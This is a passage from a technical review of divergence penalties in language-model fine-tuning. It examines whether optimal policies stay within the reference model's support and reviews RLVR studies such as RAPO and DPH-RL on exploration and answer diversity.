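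| Policy | Red (risk 1) | Blue (risk 2) | Yellow (unseen, risk 0) | Average risk | 0.1 × forward KL | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best inside the support | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0 | 1.048 | 0.085 | 1.133 |
| Outside the support | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.925 | 0.100 | 0.265 | 0.365 |

The policy that leaves the reference model's support has three times the penalty of the other policy but only a tenth of the risk, and its loss is less than a third as large. It is also optimal among all policies, according to the forward KL formula for policies that leave the support.

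A much smaller move gives the same result. If we shift 0.01 of the best inside policy's probability to "yellow" and scale the other two answers down in proportion, the average risk falls by about 0.0105 and the penalty rises by about 0.0010. Their sum drops from 1.133 to 1.1235.

The example meets every condition of the theorem. Daunas and colleagues prove that with a finite set of models, a suitable λ exists for every positive coefficient. The example can also come from an ordinary learning problem, in which the models are the three rules "multiply the input by 0", "by 1" and "by 2", the training data is a single input of 1 with the correct output 0, and error is the absolute difference. The rules then have risks of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference gives probability ½ to each of the last two.

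### The step that fails

The 2023 paper leaves the proof of the lemma to a technical report, but the longer paper prints one in an appendix. It takes any candidate policy σ and splits it in two. Let s be the total probability that σ gives to reference responses. Let σ_in be its distribution over those responses, rescaled to add up to 1, and σ_out its distribution over everything else. Then KL(p‖σ) = KL(p‖σ_in) − log s, and the cost of σ is

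s · risk(σ_in) + (1 − s) · risk(σ_out) + β · KL(p‖σ_in) − β log s

The proof drops the second and fourth terms, neither of which can be negative. That leaves a lower bound:

cost(σ) ≥ s · risk(σ_in) + β · KL(p‖σ_in), with equality only if s = 1

The bound is correct, but it doesn't imply the proof's conclusion that every best policy has s = 1 and therefore stays inside the support. The right-hand side counts only a fraction s of the risk of σ_in, so it isn't the cost of σ_in. A policy's cost can exceed this bound and still be much lower than the cost of any policy inside the support.

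In the example, s is 0.075 and σ_in answers "red" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. The outside policy's penalty is 0.365, which exceeds the bound of 0.106. But the proof works only if that penalty is at least as large as σ_in's, which is 1.339.

To get from the bound to the lemma, the proof needs an assumption that it never states:

(1 − s) · (risk(σ_in) − risk(σ_out)) ≤ −β log s

The left side is the risk saved by moving probability outside the support, and the right side is the extra penalty for doing so. The 2023 paper describes the same comparison in words, so the explanation of the lemma assumes what the lemma was supposed to prove. In the example, the saving is 1.233 and the extra penalty is 0.259.

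The missing inequality can't be proved in general, because its right side depends only on β and s, not on the rewards. Moving half of a policy's probability outside the support adds β log 2 to the penalty, about 0.07 when β = 0.1, however much better the unseen responses are than the reference responses.

The argument from equivalence fails at the same place. With λ = −0.9475, the relabelled risk is about −2.95 for "red" and 0.05 for "blue", but for "yellow" it would be the logarithm of −0.9475, which is undefined. The reverse KL problem reproduces the best policy inside the support, but there is no relabelled risk for "yellow", the response that would take the policy outside it.

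Daunas and colleagues require λ + risk(y) to be positive for every response in the reference support. Also requiring the sum to be non-negative for every response outside the support fixes the theorem. Their solution then satisfies the full optimality conditions and is the best policy overall. If the sum is negative for any response outside the support, the best policy leaves the support.

Their experiment isn't evidence for either side of the dispute. The reference was uniform over the whole square of candidate models, so no candidate was outside its support. They compared the two directions of KL on telling handwritten sixes from sevens, with 100 random draws of training and test images. Reverse KL reached the lower test error, while forward KL had a smaller gap between training and test error.

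Nobody appears to have published a correction or a reply. The journal version, Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), came out in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. The 2026 paper on general f-divergences still cites earlier work as having established that the solution keeps the reference support under forward KL.

### Where the claim is true

The claim holds for any method that can only select among responses that the reference model has produced. Rejection sampling, for example, draws a response from the reference model, then keeps or discards it with a probability that depends on its risk. To produce the best inside policy from the table, the sampler would keep every "red" and about one "blue" in twenty. It could never output "yellow", because the reference model never produces it. For such a method, absolute continuity is a real limit on what the generator can output, and the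 formulas in all four papers give the correct weights wherever their conditions hold.

The view also holds when no unseen response has a low enough risk. Daunas and colleagues prove that under forward KL, the average risk of the best policy inside the support is β − λ. Together with the escape condition, this means the policy leaves the support exactly when some unseen response has a risk more than β below that average. In the example, the threshold is 1.0475 − 0.1 = 0.9475. If "yellow" had a risk of 0.95, Lemma 3's conclusion would hold and "yellow" would get zero probability. With a risk of 0.9, it would get a probability of 0.45.

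If the penalty is strong enough, no unseen response can have a risk below the threshold, because risk in their setup can't be negative. With "yellow" back at risk 0, its probability under the best policy is 1 − 0.75β as long as that is positive. It falls from 0.925 at β = 0.1 to 0.25 at β = 1, and reaches zero at β = 4/3, the harmonic mean of the two reference risks. For any reference distribution, the best forward KL policy stays within the support once β is at least the harmonic mean of the reference risks.

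The same floor of zero on risk makes the claim true for every β if the reference model's support includes a zero-risk response, because no response outside the support can be better. In tasks scored as right or wrong, this holds whenever the reference model has some chance of answering correctly. A correct answer outside the support then scores no higher than one inside it, so leaving the support does not improve the objective under any f-divergence penalty.

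## The view that language models have full support, so only the price matters

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (word or word piece) in its vocabulary. The softmax function then gives token i the probability exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), where z_i is its logit. An exponential is never zero, so every token has positive probability. Every finite response does too, because its probability is a product of finitely many token probabilities. On this view, the reference model's support contains every response, so a policy can't leave it under any divergence. The choice of divergence only affects the "price", which is the reward an improbable response needs before the best policy gives it a substantial probability.

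A plain softmax model does have full support, and most of the theory of regularized fine-tuning assumes this. But the penalties differ so much between divergences that the distinction between finite and infinite slopes still applies almost unchanged.

### Where the theorems use full support

The main theorem behind f-DPO combines full support with a condition on f. Wang and colleagues require f′ to be invertible and to have no value at zero. The optimal policy then determines the reward, up to a constant:

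r(y) = β f′(π(y)/p(y)) + constant

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, so the loss depends only on the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under the policy and the reference model.

The proof adds one multiplier to the optimality conditions given earlier. For each response there is a number a(y) ≥ 0, which can be positive only if the policy gives that response zero probability:

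r(y) − β f′(π(y)/p(y)) − λ + a(y) = 0

These extra multipliers would prevent the cancellation, because they can differ between responses. For both KL divergences, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences, f′ goes to minus infinity at zero, so the best policy never drops a response. Every a(y) is then zero, and only the constant λ remains.

If the reference model gives some responses zero probability, the reward can no longer be recovered from the optimal policy. When f′(∞) is finite, every such response that has positive probability under the optimal policy has reward λ + β f′(∞), whether that probability is 0.001 or 0.9. A response with zero probability under both models could have any reward up to that value.

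Something similar happens during training when the reference probability is positive but tiny. The gradient of the f-DPO loss with respect to the log-probability of a preferred response is proportional to β t f″(t), where t = π/p. For reverse KL this factor is always β. For forward KL it is β/t, so it falls to a hundredth of its initial value by the time the response is 100 times as likely as under the reference model. If people prefer "yellow" to "red" 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2. With β = 1, forward KL can match that gap only if "red" falls to half its reference probability or less, however far "yellow" rises.

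Wu and colleagues derive their optimal policy under the same two conditions and keep them for the rest of their analysis. Latham and Moharrami also require a full-support reference model in their result for general divergences, but they allow f′ to be finite at zero. Their formula gives a response zero probability when its reward is too low, so it covers chi-squared. For a finite slope they add a bound on the multiplier:

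λ > max r(y) − β f′(∞)

This is the escape condition with the inequality reversed. Full support guarantees the reversed inequality, though sometimes by a negligible margin. For example, under forward KL with β = 1, if "yellow" has a reward of 2 and a reference probability of e^(−200), the multiplier λ exceeds 2 by about 3 × 10^(−87). Double-precision arithmetic rounds λ to exactly 2, so the formula for the probability of "yellow" divides by zero. A program that solves for λ in this way needs a separate variable for the probability of "yellow", just as it would if the reference probability were zero.

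Most papers state the assumption of full support without defending it. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) do defend it, arguing that it is reasonable because developers often sample the responses for comparison from the reference model. That argument covers only the responses in the dataset that the reference model wrote. In the preference data that Latham and Moharrami use, the responses came from three models, and the reference probabilities are based on just one of them. A better defence is that a softmax over finite logits gives every token a positive probability.

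Positive probability also doesn't make a guarantee useful. Latham and Moharrami warn that a reference model can have full support and still provide poor statistical coverage, which weakens their bounds. In a more extreme case, Wu and colleagues bound the total regret of a learning algorithm, meaning how much it loses against the best policy over T rounds of comparisons. The bound grows only with log T but includes a constant that depends on f. They show this constant is 1 for reverse KL and at least 1 for forward KL.

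For forward KL, the constant works out from its definition to be the largest ratio π/p among the policies that are optimal for some candidate reward. If the optimal policy for one candidate answers "yellow" half the time, and the reference probability of "yellow" is e^(−200), the constant is about 4 × 10^86, so the theorem still holds but its bound is too large to be useful.

### Why f-DPO excludes total variation

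Wang and colleagues exclude total variation and chi-squared from their theorem and leave total variation to future work. Their condition depends on f′ near zero, not on the slope of f at infinity. It therefore admits forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, which allow the policy to leave the reference model's support, and excludes chi-squared, which prevents this.

Total variation fails because its derivative stays finite at zero and has no inverse, since it takes only the values −½ and ½. If developers used total variation in the f-DPO loss anyway, the implied reward gap between two responses could only be β, 0 or −β. The loss would then have zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient-based training would not work.

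Chi-squared fails only the first test, and adding reverse KL fixes this. Wu and colleagues allow the mixture t log t + (t − 1)² because its derivative goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero.

Developers can still regularize with either divergence. The best policy under total variation just doesn't determine the reward, so f-DPO can't train towards it.

### Where the normalizer belongs

Wang and colleagues give two formulas for the optimal policy. The first divides by a normalizing constant Z:

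π(y) = (1/Z) · p(y) · (f′)⁻¹(r(y)/β)

The second, which they use in the proof, has the multiplier inside the inverse function. With every a(y) equal to zero, it is

π(y) = p(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

The two agree for reverse KL because the inverse of its derivative is an exponential, and subtracting a number inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a number outside it. In general, only the second is correct for the other divergences.

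Suppose we use forward KL regularization with β = 1, and the reference model answers "red" and "blue" half the time each, with rewards of −1 and −2. The first formula gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, it gives 0.6 and 0.4, even though subtracting the same amount from every reward can't change the best policy. The second formula gives 0.71 and 0.29 in both cases, because λ falls by 1 along with the rewards.

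Misplacing the constant also hides cases where the policy leaves the reference support. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of the reference responses add up to 1, so the first formula always appears to keep the policy inside that support. With λ inside, these probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the policy places the rest on responses outside the support.

Wang and colleagues describe the normalizing constant as an obstacle for divergences other than reverse KL, because estimating it would take many samples. This obstacle comes from the first formula. When the normalizing constant is inside, it is an additive constant in the reward, so it cancels for every divergence their theorem covers.

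### The price of an almost impossible response

Now give "yellow" a small positive reference probability q, and let "red" and "blue" share the rest. As before, "yellow" has reward R and the other two have reward 0. For a differentiable f that satisfies the theorem's conditions, "yellow" and the reference responses have equal marginal value at the best policy, so

R = β [f′(π/q) − f′((1 − π)/(1 − q))]

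where π is the policy's probability of "yellow". Setting π = ½ gives the reward at which "yellow" takes half of the policy's probability. The same equation works for chi-squared here, because the best policy keeps all three responses. The table shows the results for β = 1.

| Penalty | q = 0.01 | q = e^(−20) | q = e^(−200) | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon (f-DPO form) | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
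| Forward KL | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | 20 | 200 | ∞ |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 5 × 10^8 | 7 × 10^86 | ∞ |

For total variation, the entries mark the reward at which the probability of "yellow" jumps from q to 1.

Let q be the reference's probability of an answer. Under total variation, Jensen–Shannon and forward KL, the penalty for giving that answer a fixed probability hardly changes once q is small, and it approaches its value at q = 0. Under reverse KL the penalty grows as log(1/q), and under chi-squared as 1/q. Full support therefore rules out strictly leaving the support, but under the first three penalties the policy can still often give answers that the reference almost never gives. For example, under forward KL with q = e^(−200), the best policy gives "yellow" a probability of about 10q at R = 0.9 and 0.2 at R = 1.25. Nobody could distinguish these policies from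 the ones at q = 0 by looking at their answers.

Reverse KL changes more. With q = e^(−200), "yellow" has a probability of 0.00005 at R = 190 and 0.99995 at R = 210, so the prohibition becomes a high reward threshold, near R = 200. Whether a learned reward ever reaches it depends on how heavy-tailed the reward's errors are. The threshold is proportional to β, so at β = 0.1, a value that Wang and colleagues use, it falls to 20.

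The Bradley–Terry model converts these penalties into human preferences. Kim and colleagues show that the odds between two responses under DPO's optimal policy equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, people would have to prefer "yellow" by e^200 to 1 before the policy chose it half the time. A preference of 88% is enough under forward KL, and 75% is enough under Jensen–Shannon.

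Kim and colleagues mark f-DPO as failing to preserve DPO's optimal policy, and these figures show how large the change can be. Their method, Bregman preference optimization, varies the loss used to fit the policy but keeps DPO's optimal policy as the target. With enough model capacity and full support in the data, all its versions therefore penalize departures from the reference model as reverse KL does.

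A finite slope doesn't always mean that a small reward is enough at realistic probabilities. The α-divergence with α = 0.01 has a slope of 100, so it strictly allows escape. At q = e^(−20), "yellow" needs a reward of 18 to take half the probability, close to the 20 it needs under reverse KL. At q = e^(−200) it needs 87, and the required reward levels off near 101 only for much smaller q. For a model with full support, the required reward as a function of q is more informative than whether the slope is finite.

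### One response or a kind of response

A probability of e^(−200) is normal for a good answer of a few paragraphs, so it doesn't show that the answer is gibberish. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of e^(−1), about 37%, the whole answer has a probability of e^(−200). The reference model can phrase a long answer in so many ways that it will almost never produce any particular one.

It is therefore more useful to read q as the total probability of a kind of response, such as all gibberish or all answers in the wrong language. If all responses of that kind have the same reward and f is differentiable and strictly convex, the best policy multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. The group then behaves like a single response with reference probability q. If the reference model produces gibberish once in 1,000 answers and the reward model overrates all of it equally, the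 reverse KL price with β = 1 is about 6.9, however long the gibberish is. If the reward model overrates only one string, q is the probability of that string and the price may be in the hundreds.

Effective support is the set of responses, or kinds of response, that the reference model produces often enough for developers to see in practice. It has no sharp boundary because it depends on how many samples someone draws. In a million samples, a kind of response with a probability of one in a million has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of one in 100 million has about a 1% chance.

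That second kind would normally be outside the effective support, yet its reverse KL penalty is only 18, compared with 2 for forward KL and about 100 million for chi-squared. Reverse KL protects much better than forward KL here, but its penalty grows only logarithmically as the reference probability shrinks, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid behavior the reference model almost never produces.

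An answer can also be improbable under the reference model without being bad. A policy that always gives one ordinary 200-token answer has a total variation of almost exactly 1 from the reference model, and so does a policy that always gives one string of random tokens. Reverse KL is larger for the random-string policy, because its string is far less probable. But it is still 200 for the ordinary-answer policy, even if that answer is as good as any other.

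### Where exact zeros come from

The softmax argument applies to the probabilities a model computes. Developers often change those probabilities before sampling, and some changes introduce exact zeros.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen cutoff. Wang and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.95 to generate the answers for their diversity measurements. If a model gives "red" a probability of 0.5, "blue" 0.46 and "yellow" 0.04, this cutoff keeps "red" and "blue" and sets "yellow" to zero, although sampling without the cutoff would produce "yellow" about once in 25 answers.

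Truncation applies at every token, so a response falls outside the truncated support if even one of its tokens is outside the kept set. If truncation removes 5% of the probability at each of 200 steps, only about 1 in 28,000 of the full model's responses would remain in the truncated support. Truncation can therefore assign zero probability to much ordinary text.

Truncation affects the theory only if the truncated model serves as the reference in the penalty. In f-DPO, the loss uses the models' own probabilities, which truncation at evaluation time doesn't change. If developers did penalize divergence from the truncated distribution, the reverse KL penalty for "yellow" in this example would rise from 3.2 to infinity, while the forward KL penalty would rise only from 1.84 to 2. The policy could then leave the reference's support under forward KL.

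Masking sets chosen tokens' logits to minus infinity, which gives them zero probability after the softmax. Developers use it to ban tokens or to force output into a fixed format, such as valid code. If the policy and the reference model share the same mask, neither can produce the banned text, so the policy can't leave the reference model's support that way. If only the reference model has the mask, the policy can leave its support, and the divergence's slope at infinity determines the penalty. If only the policy has the mask, it gives zero probability to responses that the reference model can produce, and forward KL becomes infinite. Some programs use a large negative number, such as −10^9, instead of minus infinity. The probability is then mathematically positive, and the reverse KL penalty is about a billion per banned token.

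Numerical underflow rounds very small probabilities to zero. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about e^(−103), so e^(−200) rounds to zero, and most long answers would have probability zero if programs stored their probabilities directly. Programs avoid this by working with log-probabilities, such as −200, and computing reverse KL requires only the difference between two of them.

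Other divergences need the ratio itself, and rounding affects them differently. The derivative for forward KL contains p/π, which rounds to zero when the reference probability is small enough. Zero is the correct limit, and the program then treats the response as if it were outside the reference's support. The derivative for chi-squared contains π/p, which overflows to infinity in 32-bit arithmetic above about e^89, so a very large finite penalty becomes infinite.

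Adjustments made for convenience can change how much extra reward an unlikely answer needs, and by more than rounding does. In their experiment, Latham and Moharrami divide each response's log-probability by its length before turning the scores for two candidates into reference probabilities. They note that the result isn't the original model's distribution restricted to that pair. For example, if two 200-token answers have log-probabilities of −200 and −400, the original model's odds between them are e^200 to 1, but after the division they are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. With Latham and Moharrami's penalty coefficient of 0.3, the extra reward the rarer answer needs to reach a probability of one half under reverse KL falls from 60 to 0.3.

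## The view that leaving the support is useful

Some researchers want a policy to give answers that its reference model rarely or never gives. They mostly work on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this check instead of a learned reward model, typically with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

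The usual measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. RLVR normally raises pass@1. But as k grows, the base model (the pretrained model that training starts from, usually also the reference) tends to catch up with the trained model and often overtakes it. This suggests that training makes the policy better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, without adding many new ones.

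In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) blame the ceiling on reverse KL, which confines the optimal policy to the reference model's support. They propose using forward KL instead.

### Forward KL with an entropy bonus

A common way to encourage exploration is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. Deng and colleagues show that this doesn't help under reverse KL. With τ as the weight of the bonus, the optimal policy is proportional to

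p(y)^(β/(β+τ)) · exp(r(y)/(β+τ))

The exponent flattens the reference distribution, so rare responses become more likely, but a response with p(y) = 0 still gets nothing.

Under forward KL with the same bonus, the optimal probability of a response outside the support is

π(y) = exp((r(y) − λ)/τ − 1)

This is positive for every response, whatever its reward, because the marginal value of entropy is infinite at zero probability. The entropy bonus therefore removes the reward threshold that applies under forward KL alone. It also spreads the probability outside the support over more responses. If "yellow" has a reward of 2 and "green" 1.9, forward KL alone puts all of that probability on "yellow". With the entropy bonus at τ = 0.1, "yellow" gets only e ≈ 2.7 times as much as "green".

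Deng and colleagues checked the formula on a small set of tokens, some with zero reference probability. Gradient ascent on the objective reached the same policy as the formula, and the policy put more probability on the tokens outside the reference's support when their rewards rose.

The formula proves that the policy can leave the support, but not that it will leave for good answers. There are about e^11,900 strings of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, so a uniform distribution over them has an entropy of about 11,900 nats. With τ = 0.001, random text would get an entropy bonus of 11.9, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The exact optimum would then be mostly random text, with a little probability left on the reference responses to keep forward KL small. A short training run that starts at the base model needn't get near this optimum, so the optimum is a poor guide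 to what such a run will find.

### The reweighted reference

Deng and colleagues' full method, RAPO, also changes the reference distribution. It replaces p with a distribution proportional to p^φ(r), where the exponent φ(r) rises with the reward. The reference is therefore flatter after a wrong answer, which weakens its pull towards the usual choices, and stays closer to the original after a correct one.

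One of their two choices is φ(r) = 1/(2.2 − r), which gives an exponent of 0.45 for a wrong answer and 0.83 for a correct one. If one token is 900 times as likely as another under the base model, it is about 22 times as likely under the reweighted reference after a wrong answer and about 290 times as likely after a correct one. They apply the reweighting token by token, so normalizing only requires a sum over the vocabulary.

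Raising a zero probability to a positive power leaves it at zero, so reweighting never adds responses to the support. It only lowers the penalty on rare responses that the reference can already give. The algorithm also replaces the reference with the current policy after each round of training, so over several rounds the policy can move far from the base model, whichever divergence it uses.

### The mathematics results

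Deng and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on about 8,000 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They built on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested the models on 30 questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 29 from the 2025 exam.

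They drew 2,048 answers per question to estimate pass@1024. They also reported results on a "hard" subset, the questions that the base model got wrong in all 2,048 answers. "RAPO-light" is their method without the reweighted reference.

| Method | 3B, AIME 2024 (hard) | 3B, AIME 2025 (hard) | 7B, AIME 2024 (hard) | 7B, AIME 2025 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.646 (0) | 0.600 (0) | 0.777 (0) | 0.646 (0) |
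| GRPO with reverse KL | 0.656 (0.125) | 0.646 (0.175) | 0.744 (0.250) | 0.657 (0.166) |
| RAPO-light | 0.661 (0.125) | 0.706 (0.300) | 0.688 (0.200) | 0.800 (0.220) |
| RAPO | 0.630 (0.125) | 0.653 (0.249) | 0.809 (0.350) | 0.714 (0.479) |

The best RAPO variant beats reverse KL on all four full tests, but which variant is best differs between tests. RAPO-light offers the most direct comparison of the two divergences. It clearly beats reverse KL on AIME 2025 with both models, but on AIME 2024 it matches reverse KL with the smaller model and does worse with the larger one. This comparison is still imperfect because RAPO-light has an entropy bonus, and Deng and colleagues describe the baseline only as GRPO with reverse KL, so the baseline may not have one.

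The hard subsets are also very small. The 7B base model scored 0.777 on AIME 2024, so it solved at least 24 of the 30 questions, and at most six were hard. RAPO's lead of 0.35 to 0.25 on those questions amounts to less than one question. Its lead on the hard AIME 2025 questions is larger, at up to about three questions out of ten. The table has no error bars.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that RAPO's advantage shrinks when it gets fewer attempts. Broader exploration takes some probability away from answers that already worked.

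### Whether reverse KL caused the ceiling

The reverse KL policy also solved between an eighth and a quarter of the hard questions. It would have solved none of them if the base model had failed because the correct answers were outside the reference model's support, and if reverse KL had kept the policy within that support.

The penalty coefficient also makes the explanation doubtful. Deng and colleagues set it to 0.001, which makes the reverse KL penalty far too small to stop the policy from giving rare correct answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimal policy under reverse KL multiplies the odds of answering correctly by e^1,000. If the base model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts, this policy would answer it correctly almost every time. The optimal policy under forward KL with the same coefficient would do so about 99.9% of the time.

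But the policy first has to sample those answers. Each training step used 512 questions with eight answers each, and the 7B run lasted 100 steps, or about 51 answers per training question. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, the chance of sampling it at least once in 51 tries is about 0.005%. Until the policy produces a correct answer, the group's rewards are all zero and the reward term gives no gradient for that question, whatever the penalty.

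The support argument also applies to each prompt separately. The AIME questions weren't in the training data, so the penalty never applied to the policy's answers to them. Any improvement on those questions came from changes to the model's shared parameters, which the formula for the optimal policy doesn't describe.

Forward KL may still help exploration during training. It discourages unusual text less than reverse KL does, because the penalty for a sampled answer levels off as its reference probability falls. The policy may then try more varied approaches on the training questions, and may keep doing so on new ones. This explanation fits the gains on AIME 2025 and doesn't require the optimal policy to leave the support.

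### How unlikely the new answers were

None of these experiments measured how unlikely the newly found answers were under the reference model. For the hard questions, Deng and colleagues report only that the base model failed all 2,048 attempts at each one. A question that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 13% chance of being included in the hard subset. On a fresh set of answers, the model's pass@1024 on that question would be about 64%.

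The base model scores zero on the hard subset by construction, because the same 2,048 answers were used to define the subset and to compute the score. A fair control would sample the base model again. This selection effect may explain some of the trained models' success on these questions, including that of the reverse KL policy.

The sampling settings also made rare answers rarer. Deng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and with a top-p cutoff of 0.95. A question could therefore count as hard because its solution needed one token that the cutoff removed. The trained policy could solve it by raising that token's probability slightly, while staying well within the base model's support.

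Researchers could test this directly with little compute. They could compute the base model's log-probability for each new correct answer and compare it with those for the base model's own answers of similar length, since almost any long answer is improbable. They could also find the least likely token in each new answer and check whether the cutoff would have removed it. If the new answers looked ordinary on both measures, the policy would have become better at reaching solutions inside the effective support. If they were far less likely than the base model's own answers, that would be much stronger evidence that the policy had left that support.

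### Using the same divergences to keep old solutions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use forward KL and Jensen–Shannon for nearly the opposite purpose, to keep the variety of solutions that the reference model already has. Forward KL suits this because it penalizes the policy for dropping responses that the reference model gives. Their argument does not use the fact that forward KL's penalty is finite for text outside the reference model's support.

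Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training question from the starting model. Questions with enough correct answers (six for Llama and seven for Qwen) count as mastered, and the rest go into an exploration set. The policy maximizes reward on the exploration set with no divergence penalty. On the mastered questions, it only minimizes its divergence from the starting model, using that model's stored correct answers. With forward KL, this amounts to continued supervised training on those answers, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsal.

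The slope at infinity doesn't matter on either set, because the exploration questions carry no penalty and the mastered ones carry no reward that the policy could gain by leaving the support. For the mathematics runs, Li and colleagues also discarded the questions that the starting model got wrong all eight times, where new kinds of answers would have been most valuable.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the BIRD benchmark to write database queries, then tested it on BIRD and on Spider, a similar benchmark not used in training. For a single attempt, they report the accuracy of the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token.

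| Training | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Every trained model in the table had a lower pass@16 than the original model. DPH-RL's drop was smaller than reverse KL's on Spider and about the same on BIRD. On seven mathematics benchmarks, however, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@k (with k from 8 to 64, depending on the benchmark) from 65.4 to 70.4 with forward KL, 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon and 68.0 with reverse KL. Average single-attempt accuracy rose from 22.3 to about 41 or 42 under all three, so the choice of divergence affected variety more than accuracy.

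Li and colleagues show the effect on variety more directly in a smaller experiment. They first taught a model five styles of solving database problems and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. With reverse KL, most of its answers used a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture.

The main comparison changes both the divergence and the questions it applies to, because the reverse KL baseline applies its penalty to every question and DPH-RL applies its penalty only to mastered ones. Li and colleagues' runs with α-divergences help separate the two effects, since they use the same division of questions. On Spider, pass@16 rises from 80.1 at α = 0.2 to 83.6 at α = 0.8 and 85.7 with forward KL, which suggests that the choice of divergence matters there.

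The division seems to matter more for forgetting. On mathematics, the database-trained models scored an average of 48.5 with the reverse KL baseline, 57.9 at α = 0.2 and 61.0 with forward KL. The α = 0.2 divergence, the closest to reverse KL of the α-divergences tested, gave three-quarters of forward KL's improvement over the baseline.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) rule out leaving the support by their choice of target. They remove every incorrect answer from the base model's distribution, keep the relative probabilities of the correct ones, and train the policy to match the resulting distribution. A correct answer that the base model never gives therefore has zero probability in the target.

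The method minimizes an α-divergence from the policy to this target, so the divergence's slope at infinity is the penalty for a wrong answer. This slope is infinite for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL. Every divergence would give the same result if the policy could match the target exactly. Because it can't, divergences near reverse KL favour accuracy and those near forward KL favour variety.

On theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, versions close to forward KL had the highest pass@256 of all the methods compared, and versions close to reverse KL had the highest pass@1. The versions close to forward KL produced more variety even though they were not designed to leave the base model's support.

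In 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced f-DPO, partly because earlier studies had found that RLHF with reverse KL made models' answers less varied. They reported that changing the divergence let developers trade reward against diversity, and that f-DPO achieved higher reward at a given divergence than methods based on PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. f-DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so these results show how varied the trained model's answers are, but not whether a policy can discover new solutions by exploring.

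### When one strategy still takes over

Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon don't guarantee variety either. Huang and colleagues' theorem, that a large enough reward gap lets one strategy take nearly all the probability, covers both of them as well as reverse KL, and its proof gives specific thresholds. Let ν be the best strategy's reference probability, and Δ the gap between the two rewards. Their forward KL bound is

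probability of all other strategies ≤ β(1 − ν)/Δ

The best strategy has a probability of at least 1 − ε once Δ/β reaches (1 − ν)/ε. For the standard, halved Jensen–Shannon divergence, a sufficient condition is that Δ/β reaches (log 2)/ε. For reverse KL, the condition is that Δ/β reaches log((1 − ν)(1 − ε)/(νε)).

The table applies these conditions to a strategy whose probability rises from 0.25 under the reference model to 0.99. The last column gives the exact requirement when all the other strategies tie for second place.

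| Penalty | Δ/β that guarantees 0.99 in Huang and colleagues' proof | Exact Δ/β needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon (standard form) | 69 | 2.1 |
| Forward KL | 75 | 75 |

The policy concentrates under forward KL only at a reward gap 13 times as large as under reverse KL, so the theorem doesn't make the two equivalent. It concentrates at the smallest gap under Jensen–Shannon, although the Jensen–Shannon bound alone would suggest otherwise. The difference hardly matters when the penalty coefficient β is as low as 0.001, because a reward gap Δ of 0.1 then makes Δ/β equal to 100, which is enough for near-total concentration under all three.

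Under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, the same concentration can happen outside the support, as it did with "yellow" in the colour example. A policy that finds a better strategy outside the support can lose its variety by using almost nothing else.

The bounds follow easily from the optimal policies, but it is less certain that they apply to real training. Huang and colleagues treat each strategy's reward as fixed over a short stretch of training and derive it from how strongly the algorithm reinforces the strategy's answers. The theorem also does not apply when several strategies earn exactly the same reward. DPH-RL creates such a tie by design, because it gives no reward for its mastered questions, although Huang and colleagues argue that exact ties essentially never happen.

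Their experiments support the broader warning. They trained two Qwen models and a Phi model with several algorithms, including GRPO with a KL penalty and with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. In many runs accuracy rose and then fell abruptly, and neither penalty reliably prevented this. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B was correct on 43.3% of attempts with both plain GRPO and the KL penalty, and on 40.0% with the Jensen–Shannon penalty.

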